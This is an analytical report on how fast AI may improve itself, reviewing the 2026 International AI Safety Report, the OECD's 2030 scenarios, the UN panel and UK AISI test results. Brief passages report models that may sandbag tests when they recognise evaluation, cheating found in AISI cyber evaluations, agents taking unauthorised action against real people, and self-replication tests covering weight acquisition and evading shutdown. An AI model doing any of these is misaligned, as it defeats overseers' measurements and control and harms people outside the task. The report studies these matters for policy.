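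Data is a more complicated problem. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose solutions and check them automatically, so it can produce its own training data. Business strategies and scientific hypotheses are harder to check, and training on unchecked output can compound errors from one generation of models to the next. AI could therefore keep improving quickly at mathematics and code but slowly at everything else. This would not necessarily prevent a takeoff, since code is central to AI research, but people might still choose the experiments.

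#### Figures that do not fit together

The team now estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Combined, these inputs were growing 10- to 30-fold a year, up from 6- to 12-fold in the 2024 interim report. Some of this increase could reflect better measurement, as the range for algorithms comes from a study published in 2024.

Some of the projections in the International AI Safety Report contradict each other. The chapter on future capabilities first projects that the computing power used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, then a few paragraphs later gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth produces 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures may count from different dates. The report also projects that if algorithms kept improving at the top of the estimated range, developers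 in 2030 would need 10 to 100 times less computing power for the same result. But the top of that range is a sixfold gain each year, which amounts to nearly 1,300 times after four years. The middle estimate, a threefold annual gain, amounts to 81 times over the same period, which fits the projection.

None of this affects the broad conclusion that inputs can keep growing quickly until about 2030. But an official would give a very different impression by quoting the figure of 125 instead of 3,000.

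#### Extrapolating the time horizon

For capabilities, the team relied heavily on the time horizon at 80% success, which is the length of task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. For software tasks, it was 20 to 30 minutes and had doubled about every seven months for six years. If this continued, AI systems would complete tasks of several hours by about 2027 and several days by 2030. A time horizon of half an hour at the beginning of 2026 would grow to 58 hours, or about seven working days, by the start of 2030.

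The team's own October update contains a faster trend. The horizon at 50% success rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, so it doubled at least every four and a half months. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would go from half an hour to nearly 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by the start of 2030. There were decent reasons not to assume this, since one year is a short baseline and the 80% horizon had grown more slowly over the previous year, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour.

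The seven-month figure nevertheless soon looked out of date. METR's January 2026 estimates, published after the team's cut-off, implied that the 50% horizon had been doubling more than twice as fast as that since 2024. The team gave a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours for 2025, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in the same month as the report, was nearly five times as long.

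The team also warned against reading too much into the measure. Few professions would accept a worker who fails one task in five. The test tasks lack much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

The choice of success rate also led to two different descriptions of what agents can do. According to the report's list of key developments, agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair, stated that AI had become able to complete some tasks that take multiple hours. Both can be correct, since the half-hour figure is for 80% success and the multi-hour figure fits 50%, but the press release does not explain this.

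### What the 2026 report says about AI research automation

By the time of the 2026 report, developers routinely used AI to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. Bengio and colleagues accepted this and used two main pieces of evidence to assess how much it would accelerate progress.

One was a benchmark of AI research engineering on which AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but worse than people at eight-hour tasks. Even the eight-hour tasks are much simpler than real research. Researchers have to decide what to pursue when the goal is unclear, and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is an improvement. An AI that is very good at short, well-defined tasks would save them some work without removing these delays.

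The other was a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects.

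The last number presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the experts had already said 20%. These forecasters thought progress was unlikely to triple in speed even if AI systems were better than people at a month's worth of research. They must have expected something else to hold it back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Tripling is a modest speedup by the standards of this subject, so the same forecasters would presumably have considered an intelligence explosion even less likely. However, this was only a pilot, and few people have any record of predicting unprecedented events.

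The executive summary describes a dramatic acceleration as plausible but leaves out all of these percentages, including the forecasters' estimate of an 8% to 20% chance for one version of it.

The team wrote that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier. That condition is not sufficient, because when *r* is below 1, each advance still helps to produce the next one, but progress slows down.

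The chapter on future capabilities gives no estimate of *r* or anything equivalent, even though Davidson helped write it. It describes the evidence on such feedback loops as minimal, and emphasizes uncertainty about how much human oversight automated research would need and whether slow, large experiments would limit any acceleration. Most of the data that could answer these questions was available only to the companies.

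### Criticism and the team's answers

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the January 2025 report from the perspective of system safety, a field that studies accidents as failures of whole organisations as well as of machines. The paper praises the report as comprehensive and informative about fundamental problems in AI safety. Its main objection is that the team looked mostly to technical measures for solutions. For instance, a reliable system can still be unsafe if people use it in the wrong setting or without proper supervision.

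The same objection applies to the report's treatment of takeoff. How quickly AI speeds up AI research depends not only on what AI systems can do, but also on what companies allow them to do, who checks their work and what regulators require. The report left regulation out of its analysis of pace, and so treated the speed of progress largely as a technical matter.

The 2026 report partly addressed the criticism. The team renamed the chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", with sections on institutional problems and on making society more resilient. But they narrowed the report in other respects, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said they decided this after extensive consultation, that rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower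 report would complement the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Readers could criticize the 2026 report as either too alarmed or too cautious about the pace of AI progress. The charge of alarmism would be that it raised the prospect of decades of progress in years while acknowledging hardly any evidence about the feedback loop that would cause it. Readers who think it too cautious can point to the seven-month doubling time and to the fact that the report still treated a stall as plausible after two years of rapid progress.

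Bengio and colleagues discuss both worries as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They warn against underestimating new capabilities and against overreacting to technical advances that never become practical. They also call planning for several scenarios essential, which comes close to a policy recommendation, although they make no specific ones.

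Bengio sounds more worried than the report does. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks. He made some of his remarks, including those about an international agreement, as a researcher and not as Chair. The report's sections on pace are more cautious than he is, so they offer little evidence that the Chair's opinions colour the text.

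The complaint that the report is too cautious has so far held up better for capabilities than for the feedback loop. Capabilities improved faster during 2026 than the seven-month trend implied, but Cunningham and colleagues still judged the feedback loop too weak in September 2026, and the report's team was right not to claim otherwise.

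## The OECD's scenarios and the UN's expert panels

The four futures in the 2026 International AI Safety Report came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that does research for governments. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described how AI progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matched people at most or all cognitive tasks. They judged all four plausible and assigned no probabilities. The OECD published the study in February 2026 as a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members.

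The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel describes self-improving systems as where the technology is ultimately heading, whereas the OECD team treats AI's contribution to AI research as one of several things that might cause an acceleration.

### How the OECD built its scenarios

The OECD team reviewed the research literature, extrapolated past trends and interviewed nine experts, using information available up to October 2025. Eight of the experts held university posts and the ninth worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the interviews are a poor guide to what people at the frontier AI companies believed. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios.

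Bengio was one of the nine, along with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control. Members of the Safety Report's writing team also contributed to the OECD study, and the team then adopted the study's scenarios. Because some of the same people shaped both documents, the agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

### The capability indicators

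Officials can rarely learn much from an AI benchmark score about which human skills a system could replace. In *From PISA to AI*, OECD staff wrote that policymakers still lacked a systematic measure of AI capabilities that was both comprehensive and easy to understand. To provide one, the OECD released nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, each with five levels, where level 5 means full human equivalence. The work took five years, and 32 experts wrote the technical report behind the indicators while another 25 reviewed it.

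Each indicator combines several related abilities. The metacognition indicator, for example, covers whether a system can evaluate its own reasoning, identify the limits of its knowledge and pick out the relevant information in a complex task. A system that moved from level 2 to level 3 would be better at detecting when its strategy was failing, so it would need less supervision on long tasks.

When the OECD published the indicators, it placed the best AI systems at level 2 or 3 on all nine, based on how they performed in late 2024. Hobbs and colleagues then gave hypothetical scores for 2030 in each scenario:

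| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
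| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The indicators are useful for comparing AI with people but less useful for judging takeoff speed. None of them measures how well AI can do AI research. A system might automate much of that work while staying at level 2 in robotics, and its average score would not show this. The levels are also broad. The best systems could store and retrieve enormous amounts of information but barely learn anything new after training, and they received a single rating of 3 for knowledge, learning and memory.

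The OECD team was also using old scores. It took the late-2024 levels as its starting point for 2025, although AI systems had since reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The OECD acknowledged the framework's limitations and released the indicators as a beta version.

### The four scenarios

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though more people use them. They can quickly do many tasks that would take a person hours, but they need detailed instructions and careful checking. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of the sound barrier and rising drag. In support of a stall, they cite signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. Training models to reason might also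 help little outside mathematics and programming. But they think developers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and that even disappointing increases in scale should bring some improvement.

A complete stall looks unlikely. Every source of improvement would have to fail at about the same time, unless investment collapsed or governments intervened, which the OECD team also considers. Progress could slow if only some of those sources weakened.

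In the slower scenario, AI systems do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but people still define the tasks and review the important decisions. The historical parallel is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until they had found the easy ones. The main reason to expect a slowdown is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, so progress depended on investors being willing to spend more and more. They were still willing in 2025. Analysts projected that the five US companies with the highest capital spending would spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, though some of that money would pay for running existing models for customers.

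If progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can carry out many entirely computer-based professional projects that would take a person about a month. People set the goals and limits, and the systems work within them largely on their own. They still don't learn continuously, but frequent retraining and better record-keeping let them learn on the job to some extent. This scenario requires only five more years of progress at the pace of the previous five. Larger models had reliably performed better for more than a decade, and the inputs could probably keep growing until 2030. However, developers might be unable to close the gaps in continual learning, creativity and self-monitoring with any method they try.

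Hobbs and colleagues also asked whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, showed that the gains from scaling were running out. Users did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o in a public ranking. But it scored 99.6% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition, where GPT-4o had scored 42%, and it could complete 26-minute programming tasks 80% of the time, while GPT-4o managed only two-minute tasks at that rate. Some of the experts suggested that most users never ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference. The release was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-5.

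In the fastest scenario, AI reaches human level on seven of the nine indicators and trails people only in physical work. It pursues broad goals, revises them when circumstances change and can do almost any professional job done on a computer. The parallel is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. Two variants go further. In one, which the authors call artificial general intelligence, AI also matches people at physical tasks. In the other, it becomes superintelligent, exceeding the most capable people at most or all tasks.

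The OECD team does not rank the scenarios and writes that assigning likelihoods to them would be difficult. But when asked what they expected by 2030, the experts it interviewed described capabilities that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Some also considered the fastest scenario, or even superintelligence, plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. The team does not report how many held each view.

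A scenario could therefore count as plausible even if only a few of the nine took it seriously. "Plausible" here means that the evidence was too weak to rule an outcome out. An official who gave each of the four scenarios a 25% chance would be assigning odds that neither the authors nor the experts had claimed.

### The arithmetic behind the scenarios

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's time horizon at 50% success. For software, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

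| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These durations include nights and weekends, because they are based on a month of 43,830 minutes. The 24 days are therefore 576 hours of human work, or about 14 forty-hour weeks, and the two days are more than a full working week. A reader who assumed eight-hour working days would underestimate the two middle scenarios by a factor of three.

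The assumptions for slowing and accelerating progress resemble the two cases in the simple feedback model, where *r* measures how much AI software improves as research accumulates. If the time horizon stood for software quality, doublings that each took 30% longer than the last would imply an *r* of about 0.73, and doublings that each took 10% less time would imply about 1.18. However, the OECD team did not estimate *r*, and its rates also include the effects of more chips and more money. The two scenarios therefore illustrate progress on either side of the threshold but provide no evidence about which side AI research is on.

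The authors call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how other rates would change the forecast. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario, which is roughly human-level, in 2027. If each took only 3% less, it would do so in 2034. With no acceleration, the date would be 2037, although an energy shortage could slow progress after 2030. The assumed rate of acceleration therefore changes the date by up to ten years, and nobody had good evidence for any of these rates.

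The study's starting point was already out of date. Elsewhere, the study gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 217 minutes. From that figure, steady progress would have led to a time horizon of about 39 days instead of 24. By the month of publication, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon three times as long as the stall scenario gives for 2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the one in the study.

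Other kinds of task gave very different results. The time horizon doubled every 2.5 months for science questions but only every 20 months for autonomous driving. When operating a computer by sight, AI systems could manage tasks of less than two minutes, yet in the scenario of steady progress they complete tasks of more than a month by 2030, an increase of more than 20,000-fold. The authors acknowledge that they had less data for these fields than for software, but the gap between driving and science supports one of their broader conclusions, that AI could reach human level in digital work well before physical work.

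### How the OECD treats AI that improves AI

Hobbs and colleagues briefly discuss the use of AI in AI development. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of US programmers' Python code. Some systems have also found better algorithms on their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for instance, generates many candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and keeps refining the best ones, and it has improved several algorithms used in AI systems. The method depends on automatic testing, so it works much better for making a calculation faster than for deciding which research question matters.

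The evidence on programmers' productivity was mixed. The workplace experiments found a 26% gain, and the paper also cites a trial in which AI tools improved completion times by 30% without harming code quality. In the trial where AI slowed experienced developers down, the developers believed it had made them faster. This is a good reason to be careful with later estimates of AI's effect on AI research, many of which rely on engineers' reports about their own work.

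In the fastest scenario, progress comes from larger training runs, new breakthroughs, and AI coding assistants that make "increasingly substantial contributions" to AI development. The scenario would still hold if people did all the important research. But in support of it, the paper says that AI systems could find new algorithms on their own or help human engineers test ideas faster. For the superintelligence variant, it again lists research by AI systems as a possible cause, along with breakthroughs by human researchers and further scaling. None of the scenarios uses the terms "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion".

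The OECD team mentions the usual obstacles to a feedback loop: scarce energy and computing power, and ideas that get harder to find. It does not weigh these obstacles against the benefits of better AI researchers, so it leaves open whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner.

One of its sources of uncertainty, whether limited computing power would slow algorithmic progress, is especially important for that question. Some research suggests that the most transformative recent algorithms greatly improve large AI systems but bring little or no benefit to small ones. If so, automated researchers could not find such algorithms through experiments that use little computing power, and progress would depend on the supply of chips. Another analysis concluded that limits on computing power were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, a takeoff driven by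 software alone is much more plausible.

The authors also pointed to a possible slowdown. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing tenfold a year, far faster than the total available for training. They expected it to reach that total in 2026 and then grow only about fourfold a year. This would remove one source of rapid gains, although more efficient hardware and training could partly make up for it.

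To allow for uneven progress, the team added two variants to each scenario. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stall scenario, AI gets better at programming and mathematics while its other abilities hardly change. Programming and mathematics are among the most useful abilities for AI research, so these gains might speed up research enough to end the stall. The authors do not consider this possibility, and none of their eight variants describes AI that is excellent at AI research but weak at most other things.

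### The UN's scientific panel

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the following year. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

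The panel's mandate is to assess the science regularly and record where researchers agree and disagree, without recommending particular policies. Its members serve in a personal capacity and are responsible for the report's text. The report therefore does not represent the views of the UN, and the two American members' participation does not mean the US government supports the findings. The members describe the report as a broad consensus, meaning that no member has to agree with every point.

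In its press release of 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. By then, Bengio's other project had produced two full reports with the support of about 30 countries, though it concentrated on risks and had no permanent UN mandate. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 and shorter thematic briefs in the meantime. The preliminary report covers subjects from food security to children's rights, and has only a few pages on the pace and direction of AI progress.

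### What the panel concluded about speed

The United Nations panel, relying mainly on two measures, wrote that AI progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. METR's time horizon had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months over the longer period. If the time horizon started at the OECD's 137 minutes and doubled every 4.6 months, it would reach the study's limit of one month in a little over three years, well before 2030.

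Scores on individual tests had risen quickly too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top score went from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

These figures are good evidence that capabilities were improving faster than before, but they do not show why. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, around when both trends became steeper. The largest cloud companies' spending on equipment and buildings was also on course to rise about fivefold between 2023 and 2026, to $770 billion. A new training method and much more money could explain a good deal of the acceleration, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. The panel shows the growth in both spending and capabilities but does not try to separate the causes.

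The panel also found reasons to doubt the measurements. Models can memorise published answers during training, which makes progress look faster than it is. But some models appear to recognise when people are testing them, and they could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. The panel had no estimate of how large either error was, so progress could be faster or slower than measured.

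Companies also control much of the evidence. According to the panel, government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and developers design most of the safety tests. Some companies had begun to restrict access to their most dangerous models, using risk thresholds they set themselves. The panel noted elsewhere that access to frontier models was becoming more important for building the next generation. If companies use their restricted models for research, outsiders will have the least information about the systems that most affect takeoff speed.

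### What the panel concluded about self-improvement

The United Nations panel discussed research automation in two short points in a section on AI agents. In one, it repeated the finding that agents beat people only on short research engineering tasks, and added that AI systems had steadily improved on tasks from data science competitions. The panel treated these results as a minimum because AI had improved since they were published.

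The other is that AI developers reportedly used AI to generate 75% of their new code. The panel wrote that this creates a feedback loop, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress, and that the loop would make a loss of control more likely. But the share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of how much AI speeds up research. If programming is a quarter of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes three-quarters as long as before. The panel does not mention the trial in which AI slowed developers down, or consider in this passage whether scarce computing power or harder problems would weaken the loop.

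Its outlook for the technology is more striking. The panel wrote that AI was advancing from reasoning models towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". It divided the future into three stages:

- In the short term, developers build larger models, and early agents handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, AI gets better at understanding cause and effect, many agents work together and AI merges with robotics.
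- In the long term, agents organise and improve themselves, and the technology undergoes "exponential acceleration".

The panel gives no dates or probabilities for the stages. Each could last two years or twenty, so the outlook is compatible with both a fast and a slow takeoff. "Exponential acceleration" could also mean either that capabilities keep doubling at regular intervals or that the doublings come faster and faster. The OECD would call the first "Progress Continues" and the second "Progress Accelerates".

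The heading describes these stages as possible trajectories, but they form a single path, with no version in which progress stalls. The panel mentions that shortages of energy and high-quality data hamper steady progress, but it does not explain why AI would still reach the final stage. The evidence in its report is mostly about agents that still need human direction. This is a surprisingly confident account of a disputed question for a body whose mandate includes recording scientific disagreement. Perhaps the panel compressed a longer discussion too far, and the comprehensive report will have more room to set out the alternatives.

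The panel was more careful about the economic effects of rapid progress. It cites forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. In a large survey that included economists and AI researchers, the median economist expected US total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, the estimate was between 1.9% and 2.0%.

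Most of the disagreement in that survey was among people asked to assume the same speed of AI progress. They disagreed about how quickly businesses would adopt the technology and what would happen to workers. Even if governments knew how fast AI capabilities would improve, they would still face much of the uncertainty about jobs and growth.

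## What government AI institutes have measured

Government AI institutes run their own tests on frontier AI, so they do not have to rely on companies' results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing in November 2023 and had examined more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. Its best-known figures show how long a cyber security task AI can complete without help, and how quickly that length doubles. The prime minister has used these figures to warn about recursive self-improvement, although AISI has published much less on how well AI does AI research.

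### The 2024 interviews with AI researchers

In 2024 AISI paid for a study of how AI researchers expected AI to change their own work. Owen interviewed eight people for it on behalf of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, 2024). Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the fuller version of the study, reports that three of them worked or had recently worked at large industrial laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, one was at a start-up and two were graduate students. Half had experience with large language models at frontier companies or leading open-source projects. A sample of eight can show what researchers disagree about, but not how common each view is.

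The researchers described their work as a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the results. Six stressed that planning and choosing a hypothesis were vital, but these seemed to take much less time than writing and debugging code. All eight expected automation over the next five years to come mainly in engineering, because AI systems still lacked the reliability, originality and depth of reasoning that the rest of the work requires.

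The eight researchers disagreed about how much of their work AI would automate. Two expected AI agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Most of the eight had low confidence in their predictions.

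Two years later, the most optimistic pair looked closest to the truth. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. The other six had underestimated how quickly engineering would change, at least at those companies.

Owen also showed the researchers two tests then under development. In one, an AI agent has to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, with a version that needs fewer calculations, and then measure the result. In the other, it has to find a bug in code that runs several operations at once on a graphics chip. Five of the eight thought that AI able to do tasks like the first would significantly accelerate research, and six thought the same of AI able to do tasks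 like the second. One researcher estimated that an agent able to run such experiments would automate 60% of their time, but another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

The researchers also proposed harder tests, in which an agent might have to raise a large project's score on a key measure without being told how, respond to disappointing results with new experiments, or keep improving a dataset until it trains a better model. Five of them suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, instead of testing what agents can do alone. This was good advice, because AI could greatly speed up research before it completes any project by itself. Owen concluded that tests of autonomous agents might be most useful for detecting an extreme outcome, in which AI quickly automates much of the research.

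None of these tests would show how much faster AI itself would improve. Owen noted that saving researchers' time might not speed up projects by the same amount. Three of the researchers suggested that if automated research needed too much computing power, companies might prefer to use any spare computing power for experiments and larger models.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its first public analysis of its test results, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), in December of that year. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, without naming individual models or companies. Each model normally attempted each task ten times. These were the main results for work that AI did without human help:

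| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
| Success on cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on components of self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

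The length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete a cyber task that normally requires ten years of experience. But models still struggled with longer attacks. AISI gave results for the first three stages of a nine-stage attack on a simulated network, and success rates were low on all but the easiest of the three.

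In 2025, AISI was also testing models on simplified AI research, the subject most relevant to takeoff. Its report charts the average success rate on these tasks, but the text neither describes the tasks nor discusses the results. The chart's caption refers readers to a later chapter for more about the tasks, but that chapter covers self-replication and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

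The published scores could be too low because AISI often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build custom software around them. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The scores could also overstate how well the models do real work, because success on a tidy test may not carry over. AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, though it thought the trend could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years.

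### Self-replication

The self-replication tests have the most alarming numbers in the report but are probably the least relevant to takeoff speed. They come from RepliBench, 20 evaluations that AISI designed to cover what an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produces), acquire computing power, install a copy of itself on it and keep the copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

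AISI reported results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings, and the models attempted each one separately. Outside the tests, an AI system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time, and the best models were worse at the later stages than at the early ones. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

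In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the controlled setting of a routine cyber test and taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This makes the absence of spontaneous self-replication attempts in 2025 less reassuring, although the incident did not involve self-replication.

Self-replication matters mainly for loss of control, because a system that could copy itself would be hard to shut down. A copy is no more capable than the original, so self-replication could speed up AI progress only if the copies did useful research, which would require scarce computing power.

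### How the cyber doubling time changed

In February 2026, AISI internally revised its estimate of how quickly the cyber tasks within AI's reach were getting longer. Since late 2024 their length had doubled every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its earlier estimate. Task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the new rate, compared with almost threefold at the old one. AISI published the new estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with results for two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that were well above both trends.

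Part of the change probably comes from the choice of dates. The earlier estimate used data going back to 2023, while the new one starts when reasoning models arrived. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI could not tell whether the two newest models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI found a similar jump when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI's choice of tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the jump in its results. But Epoch AI's benchmarks, like AISI's tasks, mostly measure how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software, so the two results provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

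#### The longest tasks

AISI's new estimate is based on the time horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It had the least evidence for the longest tasks, which matter most. Only six would take a person eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and few experts had been timed on them.

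Mythos Preview completed all six tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process. The tasks were therefore too short to measure the newest models precisely, a problem METR also had.

AISI also has two harder simulations of attacks on company networks. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed one of them in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the easier one three times. The models could therefore carry out long sequences of steps, but the simulated networks had no active defences and the attacker started with access. AISI did not use these simulations to estimate a doubling time because there were only two.

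In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer and nobody notices, its measured ability will be too high.

#### Computing power and the measured trend

To make models comparable over time, AISI limited each one to 2.5 million tokens per task. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) later tested how much this limit mattered. With 50 million tokens, the estimated length of tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task in the set was still 12 hours.

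Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the token limit affected the measured trend as well as the level of performance. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If that ratio also applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. A doubling time therefore depends partly on the tester's token budget, and anyone who quotes one should also give the budget.

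The same AISI study found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person. If AI research followed this pattern, a project that takes a person 160 hours would need about 160 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Automated researchers might then be able to do long projects but be too expensive to run in large numbers. AISI has found the pattern only in cyber security and software engineering, and newer models already do some tasks with fewer tokens.

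### From cyber tasks to AI research

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point as AI moved towards recursive self-improvement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* presented AISI's cyber doubling times as the basis for his comments. AISI's letter to Burnham that month also used the companies' own figures on research automation, Inc. Russia reported. Of this evidence, AISI itself measured only the cyber trend, and drawing a conclusion about takeoff from that trend takes several further steps.

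AISI's tests directly support only the narrow claim that AI can complete increasingly long tasks requiring it to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. Extending this claim to software work in general is reasonable. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's and METR's tasks differ but give similar rates, although most tasks in both sets have a clear goal and an automatic way to check the answer.

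The engineering side of AI research is a slightly bigger step. An agent that can work through unfamiliar code and find its flaws should also be useful for implementing and debugging experiments, where the researchers in Owen's study spent much of their time. Progress is uneven, though. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

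The cyber results are a poor guide to other kinds of research. In a cyber test, the agent knows what it is looking for and can tell when it has found it. Researchers often have neither advantage. AISI found that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, and suspected it helps less when feedback is delayed or noisy.

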